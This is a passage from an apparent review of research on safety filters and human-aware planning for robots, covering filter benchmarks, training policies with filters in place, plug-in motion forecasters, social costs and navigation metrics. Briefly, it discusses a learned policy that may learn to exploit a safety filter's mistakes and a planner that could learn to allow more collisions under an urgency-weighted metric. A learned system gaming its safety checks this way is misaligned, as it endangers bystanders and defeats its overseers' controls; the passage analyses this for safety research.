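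They tested it on a simulated humanoid walking near regions that represented the space people might occupy. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of the regions in 80.4% of runs. With the filter, it stayed out in 99.95% and kept 97% of its task reward. When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the average reward fell from 123 to 80 because the robot sometimes fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. A simpler filter, which corrected only the robot's walking velocity, kept 84.5% of these runs safe with an average reward of about 116.

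In the pushed runs where every method failed, the new filter reduced the depth of the robot's intrusion into the region by about 40% compared with no filter, and the simpler one by about a third. This measure doesn't include how hard the robot would have hit somebody. In the hardware demonstrations, boxes represented the person.

### The price of passing someone in a corridor

A delay caused by a safety filter may come from the rule it enforces or from the filter itself. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot 0.5 metres wide keeps close to one wall and a person of the same width stands against the other, which leaves a gap of 1.0 metre between them. The robot from the earlier separation example needs 1.09 metres at 1 metre per second, so it has to slow down.

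If it always brakes equally hard, the distance it needs at speed v is

S(v) = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

The formula requires 0.36 metres even when the robot is barely moving, made up of 0.16 metres for the person's movement while the robot reacts and 0.20 metres of margins. Setting S(v) to 1.0 gives a speed of about 0.90 metres per second. At that speed, the robot takes 2.2 seconds instead of 2.0 to cover 2 metres as it passes.

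The safety rule itself causes the 0.2-second delay, so any robot that obeys the rule is delayed, whether a separate filter enforces it or the policy learned it during training. If the theorem's conditions hold, a perfect filter adds no further delay.

An imperfect filter can add a lot of time. If its sensors could misplace the person by a further 0.3 metres, and it allowed for the whole error, the robot would have to pass at 0.52 metres per second and take 3.9 seconds. If a cruder filter allowed only full speed or a complete stop, the robot would wait for as long as the person stood there, which is a simple case of the freezing robot problem. Steering farther away would not help, because the robot is already beside the wall.

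The rule can also be stricter than necessary. The calculation treats the robot as driving straight at the person, but in the corridor it is travelling parallel to the wall, so its own movement doesn't close the gap between them. If the rule accounts for the robot's direction, only the person's possible movement and the margins matter. The required distance at 1 metre per second then falls to 0.84 metres, and the robot can pass without slowing down.

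The rule hinders the task far more when the robot has the hot pan. Adding a metre of clearance raises the required distance to 1.36 metres even at a standstill, so the robot is not allowed to pass at any speed. A better filter would not change this. The robot would have to wait, go another way or get rid of the pan.

### A filter that suits the policy

Slowing down works in the corridor, but many filters change the robot's path instead. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the path works badly with policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. A filter that pushes the arm sideways may move it somewhere no demonstration covered, and the policy may then behave erratically. Their filter, PACS, keeps the arm on its intended path and only slows or stops it. Many times a second, it calculates everywhere a nearby person could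 reach and checks that the robot could still brake in time.

The team tested PACS on three simulated tasks in which a ball moved around on a tabletop. The table shows the average success rate over 100 trials per task.

| Method | Finished the task |
|---|---|
| Standard controller, no safety check | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |
| PACS, no contact while the robot is moving | 69% |
| PACS, contact allowed below an energy limit | 72% |

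The barrier function nearly always ruined the task, so worries about outside filters are reasonable. But most of this damage came from the choice of filter, since with PACS the success rate fell only from 91% to about 70%. Even that drop may have little to do with safety. The success rate was also 70% with the safety check off, which suggests that the drop came mainly from the way PACS turns the policy's actions into a smooth trajectory.

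Römer and colleagues also ran three tasks with real people. In one, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones. In another, it took blocks from a person's moving hand, and in the third it fed somebody with a fork. They report a success rate 37% higher than with filters that change the path. Only the block-sorting task resembles working near a bystander, since in the other two the person was part of the job. The safety guarantee depends on correct limits on human speed and sensor error.

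### Filters on existing robot policies

Researchers have tested most filters for VLAs with objects as the obstacles. In December 2025, *VLSA* introduced a filter called AEGIS and a simulated tabletop benchmark for it, SafeLIBERO. The benchmark has 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with household objects in the robot's way. Each task has one version with an obstacle close to the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 runs, for a total of 1,600.

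AEGIS gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the object most likely to be in the way. The system then locates that object in three dimensions, draws an ellipsoid around it and uses a control barrier function as a filter to keep the gripper out of the ellipsoid. The filter's calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds a step, excluding the time spent finding the obstacle.

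When the robot could both move and rotate its gripper, the AEGIS filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the filter, the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then blocked the object it was meant to pick up, so avoiding collisions helped it finish the task.

On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the AEGIS filter. The filter sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had been in the policy's training data, and the policy then failed to bring it back to the goal. AEGIS also protects only against collisions with the gripper, so the robot could still hit an obstacle with its elbow.

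*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, September 2026) presents a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The filter uses depth sensors to map all the occupied space, so it doesn't need to pick out one dangerous obstacle. The team ran this filter and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with the same collision checks and gave AEGIS the correct obstacle labels, so these results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

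| Filter | No collision | Finished the task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA allowed about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but the robot finished fewer tasks with it. The difference between the two filters in the last column is within the margin of error. If the obstacles were people, the collisions in the first column would matter far more, and VLPSA would be clearly better. The third row shows that even a filter that deals only with shapes depends heavily on the task, since collisions were more than twice as common without information about what the robot was holding.

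VLPSA raised the overall success rate but lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks that varied the target object. The filter sometimes diverted the arm, and the policy then directed it to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. Neither component replanned, so the robot got stuck. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest adding a planner that looks farther ahead or bringing safety into the policy earlier.

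All the obstacles in these simulations were objects. Only a hardware demonstration included a person, who repeatedly entered the robot's workspace, as did a ball. The robot avoided both and put a banana in a bowl twice. This result is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how often the robot would hit someone. The researchers also warn that a fast obstacle could move before the filter updates its map, or require the arm to move faster than it can.

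### Obstacles that move

A filter with out-of-date information can fail even when obstacles move slowly. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added moving objects to SafeLIBERO. Each object moved slowly enough for the arm to avoid it and stopped after 1.5 seconds. They compared a filter that located the obstacle once, at the start of the run, with one that updated the obstacle's position at every step.

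In one group of tasks, the robot collided in 90.0% of runs without a filter and in 90.5% with a filter that never updated. Updating the filter at every step reduced collisions to 30.5% of runs. The mathematics of the barrier function was sound in both cases, but the filter that never updated kept the arm away from where the obstacle had been. It would fail the same way around a person walking across a kitchen.

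The updating filter also has to determine which objects the robot may touch. Park and colleagues found that part of the policy's network reliably identifies the object the robot is about to pick up, so their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. This takes less than a millisecond and needs no extra training. But the filter then depends on the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy misidentified a child's hand as the target, the filter might stop protecting the hand. The team did not test this, since none of the obstacles were people.

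### One filter for five robots

A separate safety layer would be much less appealing if every robot needed a new filter. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (September 2026) trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. The filter receives information about the scene and the position and motion of each arm segment, so it can handle arms with different lengths and numbers of joints. When it flags an action as unsafe, it replaces the action with one from a safety policy trained alongside it.

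The simulated robots did five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket, with a stationary drink box always placed in their way. The planner that chose their movements ignored the box, so any avoidance had to come from the filter. Tabbara and colleagues trained five versions of the filter, each on four robots, and tested every version on all five robots. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

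| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter clearly reduced collisions on some robots it had never trained on. It reduced them only slightly on the Franka-Panda, which has seven joints in each arm where the other robots have six, and it made them more common on the Piper, which was also new to it. Even on the robots it had trained on, the robot hit the box in about 40% of runs, a rate that would be unacceptable around people.

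Unlike AEGIS, this filter reduced task success, from 32.2% to 23.7% on familiar robots and to 29.4% on unfamiliar ones, and it still left many collisions. The experiment is evidence that a filter can partly transfer between robot bodies, but not that it can protect people during a task it wasn't trained on, because all five tasks appeared in both training and testing.

### Training with the filter in place

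AEGIS and VLPSA both correct policies that learned without them. The tile example suggests that such a policy may rely on a move the filter blocks and keep proposing it, without learning a better alternative. Two papers from September and October 2026 measured the effect of training the policy with the filter in place.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to cross the other's line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or was at fault in a collision. The researchers trained a filter against simulated opponents that tried to make it fail, then trained the policy with this filter in place. They also trained policies by four standard methods without the filter and tested those policies with and without it.

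| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added later | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run after a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Subtract a penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Limit average violations at each policy update | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adjust the penalty to meet a limit | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

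The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games and played 90.0% of them safely. Adding the filter after training made some of the other policies about as safe, but none won nearly as often. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to those policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which the filter constantly had to correct. The policy trained with the filter learned feints and sudden turns that the filter allowed.

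The team also tested one robot against a human opponent, in ten trials attacking and ten defending. The robot achieved its aim in 70% of trials in each role. It avoided violations in 80% of trials when attacking and 90% when defending, so the filter was far from perfect. Violations could include collisions, falls and leaving the field. The opponent knew exactly what the robot was trying to do and was trying to beat it, a harder test than most bystanders would present.

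*FAITH* provides a cleaner comparison because the researchers removed only the training through the filter. Without that training, the average reward in a simulated task of driving a car round a circle fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and safety fell from 100% to 98.4%. The team then froze the finished filter and trained a new policy with it. That policy scored 18.5, almost as much as the original, and was safe in every run. This shows that engineers can replace the policy without retraining the filter. The result may not extend to other tasks, because both policies did the same one.

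### Does an adapted policy still count as separate?

As with Kim and colleagues' gates, a policy that has learned to work with a filter is no longer fully independent of it. Whether this matters depends on why engineers wanted the two to be separate. Enforcement is still separate, because the filter has final control over the robot's movements and applies the same rule to every policy. Any guarantee the filter provides doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

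However, the policy may learn to depend on the filter. On tile 3, a policy trained with the filter gets the same result whether it proposes to speed up or to keep its speed, because the filter replaces speeding up with keeping speed. Training therefore doesn't teach it that speeding up there would hit the child. If the filter later failed, this policy could be more dangerous than one that had learned to avoid collisions. Engineers could test for this by switching the filter off in simulation and counting how often the policy causes harm.

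A learned filter will also allow some unsafe actions by mistake. Training rewards the policy for these actions when they help with the task, so a policy that has trained with the filter for millions of steps may be unusually good at finding the filter's mistakes.

One response is to combine the two methods, training the policy with some penalty for harming people and adding a filter that doesn't rely on that training. The policy would then still offer some protection if the filter failed, though too heavy a penalty could make the robot overcautious again. Engineers could also train with one filter and test the finished policy with another, to see whether it had learned to avoid danger or only to exploit gaps in the first filter.

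Adaptation also makes it harder to change the safety rules without hurting the robots' performance. If a manufacturer widened the required clearance after an accident, it could install the new filter without waiting for a new policy. But every policy trained with the old filter might hesitate or get stuck under the new one, and the manufacturer might have to retrain them all to get the robots working well again.

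## Does a plug-in model of people work with any planner?

A manufacturer with several kinds of robot might develop a single model of how people move, or a single penalty for disturbing them, and plug it into every robot's planner so that it doesn't have to teach each one about people separately. Engineers could then improve the model or penalty without changing the rest of the software.

To test whether a plug-in model of people works with any planner, researchers have to change one component and keep the rest the same. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks usually score a forecaster alone, on clean recorded data, without testing what a planner would do with its forecasts. A few teams have instead put different forecasters or social costs into the same robot.

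### Five forecasts, one controller

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, analysed trials with 80 people. Half took part at the University of Michigan with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and half in Toulouse with a bulky 227-kilogram one. Two people at a time built towers of coloured blocks at six small tables around a square workspace 3.5 metres across, while the robot drove from table to table. The researchers had put each person's blocks on opposite sides of the room, so the two people and the robot kept crossing paths.

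Every trial used the same controller, which simulated 2,000 possible movements and scored them for progress towards the next table, closeness to people and staying inside the workspace. Only the forecast of the people's positions over the next 4.8 seconds changed. Each pair worked alongside all five versions, in an order that varied between pairs.

The standard measure of a forecast's accuracy is the average displacement error, the average distance between where the forecast put a person and where the person actually was:

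ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖

Here s_t is the predicted position at step t, s*_t is the actual position, and T is the number of steps (12 in this study).

| Forecast | How it works | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The robot ignores people | – | – |
| Static | Everyone stays where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | Everyone keeps their current speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
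| Human Scene Transformer (HST) | A network trained on recordings of pedestrians predicts all the paths together | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | A planner works out paths for the robot and the people together, assuming that they share the effort of avoiding each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

These are large errors for a room 3.5 metres across. The constant-velocity forecast, which needs no training, was more accurate than the transformer at both sites. CoHAN's forecast was the least accurate in Michigan and almost the most accurate in Toulouse, so the ranking depended on the place, the people or the robot.

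Stratton and colleagues found that trials with lower forecast errors had lower team productivity at both sites, measured as the average of the rates at which each person and the robot reached their goals. They had expected more accurate forecasts to raise productivity and make the work feel easier and more comfortable. People did move more smoothly in trials with lower errors, but the error had no significant relationship with their ratings of discomfort or workload.

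Part of this may be because the way people walk affects how accurate the forecasts are. Someone who walks briskly finishes more towers and also covers more ground in 4.8 seconds, so the forecast can be further off. Someone who walks smoothly is easier to predict. This is less of a problem when comparing the five versions, because the same people worked with all of them.

In that comparison too, a forecast's accuracy was a poor guide to which version would work best, although changing the forecast clearly changed how the robot behaved. With CoHAN, people took less direct paths than with any other version, and they felt more discomfort than with the static or constant-velocity forecasts. The robot moved more smoothly with HST than with CoHAN or constant velocity, and one participant thought that a person might be steering it by remote control. But people felt no more comfortable with HST than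 with the two simplest forecasts.

The study extends *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), which compared constant-velocity prediction with S-GAN, a network that generates plausible paths for several pedestrians at once. Both were tested with the same controller on a robot that balances on a ball. People in the lab walked normally, marched straight ahead without avoiding the robot, or suddenly turned back. The version that drew 20 samples from S-GAN had the lowest forecasting error in all three conditions. When people walked normally, its error was 0.257 metres, compared with 0.389 for constant velocity. But the robot did not keep significantly farther from people or reach its goal significantly sooner.

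Poddar and colleagues ran only 10 or 20 trials per method in each condition, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their plots show a possible benefit, and some participants told them informally that the robot felt safer with S-GAN. The two studies come from overlapping teams and use similar controllers. Still, Stratton and colleagues had many more participants and found the same gap between forecasting well and navigating well.

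### Equal errors, different consequences

The average displacement error measures how far a forecast is from the person's true position, but not in which direction. Suppose a person walks at 0.5 metres per second and will cross the robot's path in 3 seconds, after walking 1.5 metres. One forecast puts the person's speed at 0.3 metres per second and another at 0.7. Both are wrong by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.4 after two, and so on. Over the 12 steps, they have the same average error of 0.52 metres.

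| Forecast speed | Average error | Forecast arrival at the crossing point | What the robot does if it needs 4 seconds to get across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.52 m | 5.0 s | Goes first and blocks the person |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.52 m | 2.1 s | Waits for the person to pass |

The robot made new forecasts as it drove, but Stratton and colleagues had limited it to 0.3 metres per second, so it couldn't get out of the way quickly after a bad decision. When they grouped forecasts with nearly equal average displacement errors, the errors in speed and directness still varied widely within each group. A manufacturer who chose a forecaster by its average displacement error could therefore pick one that kept sending the robot in front of people.

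Poddar and colleagues suggest another reason better forecasts may not help. S-GAN predicts the robot's path as well as the people's. If the controller then sends the robot elsewhere, the forecast for the people no longer applies, because they will respond to what the robot actually does. The controller penalised departures from the predicted path, but other terms in its objective could outweigh the penalty. This is a version of Trautman's objection to finishing the forecast before starting to plan.

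These forecasters based their predictions on past movements, so the experiments don't show whether a forecaster that predicted how people would respond to each candidate path would do better. Such a forecaster would need a different interface, because the planner would have to send it the candidate paths.

### Why the robot that ignored people got the most done

In the study by Stratton and colleagues, the robot reached the most goals per second when it had no information about people. Team productivity was also higher with this version than with HST or CoHAN. The robot drove almost straight from table to table, and people walked round it. They accelerated less around this version than around any other, perhaps because a robot that never reacts is easy to anticipate. Some said it seemed more predictable.

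This is a reason to be cautious about using productivity to choose a model of people. The participants were alert adults, and the robot moved at only 0.3 metres per second. A toddler sitting on the floor might not have moved aside. The study measured productivity, smoothness and people's impressions but not collisions, so it provides no evidence that the robot was safe. Participants also reported more discomfort with it than with HST.

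Somebody has to give way in a small room, and the robot's efficiency partly disadvantaged the people around it. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they felt more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. How much the robot should give way depends on the weights the planner gives to progress and to people's space. Even a perfect forecast can't determine those weights, and an engineer may set them differently for a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre than for one collecting empty trays.

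### People gave way less than the models assumed

CoHAN assumes that people and the robot cooperate equally. Stratton and colleagues tested this assumption with a measure called responsibility, which is positive when somebody's movement helps avoid a future collision, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the collision more direct.

| Site | Robot's responsibility towards people | People's responsibility towards the robot |
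|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

The robot did more than the people to avoid collisions at both sites. In Michigan, people's movements on average made collisions slightly more direct. They often reached around the small robot to place a block, and the robot sometimes got stuck beside their table. In Toulouse, people seem to have yielded more often to the large robot.

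The broken assumption probably explains much of why CoHAN's error was 0.56 metres higher in Michigan than in Toulouse. The errors of the other three forecasts differed by 0.11 to 0.22 metres between the sites. HST may have performed better because its training recordings included people who don't cooperate equally. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robot's size affected how far people gave way, but they can't separate this from the effects of age, culture and other differences between the sites.

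Trautman's dining-hall robot did well because it predicted that people would make room. People doing their own jobs in a cramped workspace made less room, so a model of cooperation may have to account for the robot's body and what people are busy with. Both factors are distinct from the robot's task, but they limit where a manufacturer could reuse the model unchanged.

### The same forecasts in two planners

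Keeping the controller fixed can't show whether a forecaster that suits one planner also suits another. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated driving by combining several forecasters with two planners. They chose 50 recorded traffic scenes in which a car had to respond to other road users, such as merging vehicles or pedestrians at a crossing.

Forecasters for driving usually give several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. The simpler planner uses only the most probable path. The contingency planner prepares for several and delays choosing between them until it is clearer what the other road user is doing. The table gives each combination's rate of collisions that were the car's fault and its overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes safety, progress and comfort.

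| Forecast | Collisions, simpler planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, simpler planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recording | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR, a large network | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, 86% smaller | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer, a network | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| AutoBot, a network | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
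| Simple physics | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The physics forecast ignores the road layout and the rest of the traffic. It ties for the highest driving score among the imperfect forecasts when paired with the simpler planner, but has the lowest when paired with the contingency planner. Two teams testing the same forecasters with different planners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether learned forecasts are worth having.

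AutoBot has a different weakness. Its most probable predicted path tends to jump from one moment to the next. A planner that relies only on that prediction has to keep changing its plan, which makes the car drive jerkily. The contingency planner has less of this problem because it already plans for several possibilities.

The contingency planner had fewer collisions than the simpler planner with every forecast, including the perfect one. Replacing the large MTR network with perfect knowledge of the future did not lower the simpler planner's collision rate. The contingency planner drove well until the average forecast error reached about 1.3 metres. This is fairly encouraging for plug-in models because it suggests that a planner can be built to tolerate a range of imperfect forecasters. An engineer who wants to swap forecasters freely might do better to improve the planner first.

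The collision rates are uncertain because 2% is only one scene out of 50. The other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car. This kept the comparison clean but removed the reactions that mattered so much in Michigan and Toulouse.

### The same social costs in two planners

A manufacturer could also plug in a social cost. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested two such costs in two planners on a small wheeled robot. They ran each of eight controllers five times in each of eight scenarios, for a total of 320 runs with real people.

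One planner, the dynamic window approach (DWA), considers the velocities the robot could reach in the next moment and scores where each would take it. The other, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), simulates many longer sequences of commands and favours those with low costs. The researchers tested each planner alone, with a Gaussian cost, and with a social-force cost, giving six controllers. The Gaussian cost penalises driving close to a person, especially in front of them, so the robot avoids cutting across their path. The social-force cost treats the robot and the people as if they repelled one another, and adds up the strength of these forces along each movement the planner considers.

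The other two controllers steered the robot directly with ORCA and the social force model, which researchers often use to simulate pedestrians. Neither was dependable. ORCA completed only one of its five runs in the narrow turn, which suggests that a model adequate for simulating crowds may still steer a robot poorly among people.

A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 60 seconds without hitting anything. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded in each of four of the scenarios. In the narrow turn, the robot had to enter a passage just as somebody came out, then pass another person near its goal. The "mixed" room contained one person standing still and two walking. The "curious person" deliberately kept getting in the robot's way.

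| Planner and social cost | Overtaking | Narrow turn | Mixed | Curious person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DWA, Gaussian | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DWA, social force | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| MPPI alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| MPPI, Gaussian | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| MPPI, social force | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the narrow turn, DWA was more reliable than MPPI without the social-force cost, but failed four times out of five with it. The same cost increased MPPI's successes from three to five. DWA with the simpler Gaussian cost didn't fail in any of its 40 runs across the eight scenarios.

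When DWA failed with the social-force cost, the robot had stopped partway round the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. This kind of failure could depend on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose each second of progress earns 1 point, and squeezing past a person loses 1.5 points in the first second, 0.5 in the next and nothing after that. A planner that looks one second ahead compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 1.5, so it waits. If the person doesn't move, it makes the same calculation a second later and waits again. With the same penalties, a planner that looks three seconds ahead compares a gain of 3 with a loss of 2, so it goes. Trepella and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they describe this version of DWA as overly cautious. Its one successful narrow turn took 54.9 seconds, compared with about 20 for DWA alone.

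With only five runs per planner, the difference could be luck. If both planners had the same chance of success with the social-force cost, six successes in ten runs would split five to one, in either direction, about 5% of the time. With so many scenarios and controllers to compare, a split like that could easily turn up somewhere by chance. The team's corrected statistical tests found significant differences in some measures, such as how much the robot turned, but they ask readers to treat most of the other comparisons as tendencies. The results across all eight scenarios are stronger evidence, with DWA succeeding in 39 of 40 runs alone and only 32 of 40 with the social-force cost.

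The components weren't quite plug-ins, either, because the researchers tuned each controller separately before testing it. The social-force cost did badly with DWA even after this tuning, so a manufacturer that added it to an untuned planner might do worse.

A poor match between social cost and planner mostly made the robot slow or stuck. Of the 42 failed runs, 24 ran out of time, 8 ended in a collision with the surroundings, 7 in a collision with a person and 3 in a software failure. A robot stuck in a passage obstructs people but doesn't hurt them, so the experiment is better evidence that the choice of planner changes how a social cost affects task performance than that it changes how well the cost protects people.

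The robot also had nearly perfect information about where people were. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked everyone to within millimetres, using a reflective frame each person wore round the neck. A robot using its own sensors in a kitchen would also have to handle missed detections, and some planners might tolerate those much better than others.

The benchmark included no learned policies. The team had intended to test some, but most of the policies trained by reinforcement learning with social costs navigated poorly outside simulation. One popular policy could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, whereas the other controllers made 20 a second. Some published policies were therefore far from usable on an ordinary small robot, and the benchmark can't show whether training safety and navigation together would have outperformed the plug-in costs.

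### Bringing in a learned planner only when needed

*Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much special knowledge of people a planner needs. The researchers used SCAND, 8.7 hours of recordings of people steering two robots considerately around a university campus in Texas. Their planner was move_base, an ordinary geometric planner that treats people like any other obstacle. At each moment, they gave it a goal 10 metres further along the human driver's route and compared its planned path with the path the driver took.

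The planned path counted as a match if it was within 1 metre of the human's path by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. move_base matched the human driver in more than 80% of cases. In about 5%, the two paths were more than 3 metres apart. Many of those cases called for social judgement, such as approaching a queue slowly and expecting people to make a gap.

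Planners designed with people in mind did no better. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, reports that two of them matched the human driver about 75% of the time. With a Gaussian cost added around people, move_base matched the driver only about 60% of the time. The same general kind of add-on never failed with DWA in *RESONATE*.

For the harder cases, Raj and colleagues trained a second planner to imitate the human drivers. A classifier predicted from moment to moment whether move_base was likely to act inconsiderately, and if so, handed control to the learned planner. They tested this hybrid with people at two universities, using a wheeled robot and a legged robot. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

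| Robot and situation | move_base | Learned planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, meeting head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, meeting head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid was rated best in four cases and a close second in the other two. The learned planner alone did far worse on the wheeled robot, where the researchers often had to step in to prevent a collision or the robot failed to reach its goal. It had copied human drivers better than move_base in situations like those in its training data, but worse in new ones. The hybrid switched back to move_base whenever it came too close to an obstacle, which also protected people from the learned planner's mistakes.

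The learned part of this system can't simply be plugged into any planner. The researchers trained the classifier to recognise move_base's failures, and the second planner on the cases where move_base went wrong. A different planner would fail in different places, so both parts would probably need retraining. The researchers also had to adjust the switching rules for each robot and location. The approach is still a useful way to combine hand-built and learned components, and it avoids retraining the whole robot.

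### How the choice of score changes the answer

The Gaussian cost looks harmful on the Texas recordings and excellent in *RESONATE* partly because the Texas test measured how closely a planned path resembled a human driver's, while *RESONATE* measured whether a robot reached its goal. The Hausdorff distance used to compare paths also ignores timing, so a robot that follows the human driver's exact route but arrives two seconds earlier, just as somebody steps into the way, would get a perfect score.

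People's opinions can differ sharply from such a score. In another experiment, Karnan asked 14 people to watch a robot pass them, once under move_base and once under a policy trained on the Texas recordings. They rated the learned policy 4.71 out of 5 for safety and move_base 2.89, even though move_base had often matched human drivers. The learned policy took move_base's planned path as an input, so it wasn't fully separate from the planner.

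Overall driving scores have a similar problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems on two benchmarks. One scores planned paths without letting the car act on them, and the other lets a simulated car drive and penalises it for being slow. The driving score on the second benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the first benchmark's measure of progress, but only 0.45 with its measure of avoiding collisions. Eight systems are too few for precise figures, but a manufacturer that chose components by driving score alone might end up selecting mainly for speed. In the experiment by Bouzidi and colleagues, when used with the simpler planner, the physics forecast tied for the best score of any imperfect forecast even though it had the highest collision rate.

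Since 2025, researchers have tried to find scores that agree better with people's judgements. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed overhead animations of 24 real robot runs to 70 people, who rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it anticipated people. The researchers sorted the runs into two groups by these ratings, and again by 11 common numerical measures. They then compared the groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was −0.04 with all 11 measures and 0.54 with the best combination of five, which included the robot's speed and its distance from people.

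That improvement is probably overstated, because the team tried 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs, and the best of so many probably owes something to luck. Their separate analysis of each measure is more informative. Distance from people and time to goal correlated with several of the ratings, but social work, the total of the forces in the social force model, did not.

The social-force cost in *RESONATE* also penalises social work. Participants in that study gave MPPI with this cost the highest overall rating in four of the eight scenarios, although controllers that kept farther away weren't always rated better. A quantity can therefore help one planner move well without being a good way to grade planners in general.

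Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, trained a network to predict the ratings directly. They collected 4,427 robot trajectories, all but 182 of them simulated, and asked people to score videos of them from 0 to 1. After removing inconsistent raters, they had 4,402 scored trajectories from 22 people. On trajectories it hadn't seen, the network's scores correlated at 0.80 with the raters' scores. The best single hand-made measure, the largest number of people within 0.4 metres of the robot, had a correlation of −0.42.

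The raters also received a description of the robot's errand, which the network takes into account. A language model first turns the description into numbers for factors such as urgency, risk and how much distance the robot should keep. In one test, the network scored the same movements for a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus and for a restaurant robot looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire. It penalised high speed and close passes more heavily for the robot carrying the virus, and gave the slowest trajectories scores near zero for the restaurant robot. Under this metric, a social cost that works well on one errand could work badly on another, even with the same planner and the same people.

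However, the errand had a fairly small effect on accuracy. Removing urgency and preferred speed from the network's inputs raised its average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing information about collisions raised it to 0.190. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute the weak effect of urgency to inconsistent numbers from the language model. It could also mean that raters cared mostly about the same few things whatever the robot was doing, which would make a social cost easier to reuse. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because every robot in it was simply driving to a point on the floor, and none was doing a task such as handing over an object or carrying a hot pan.

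A metric fitted to people's ratings is a poor substitute for a collision rate, because it measures what people will tolerate. One number the language model supplies is how far the errand would justify bumping into someone. Raters may well forgive a robot that brushes past them on its way to a fire. But if an engineer trained a planner to maximise this metric, as the team suggests others could, the planner might learn to allow more collisions whenever the job sounded urgent.

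## How far do people's distance preferences hold across tasks and places?

A social cost has to specify how much room people want. If people wanted the same distance everywhere, a manufacturer could set it once for every robot and errand. Researchers in social navigation still widely use four zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in the 1960s, long before robots worked near the public.

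### Hall's four zones

| Zone | Distance between people | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
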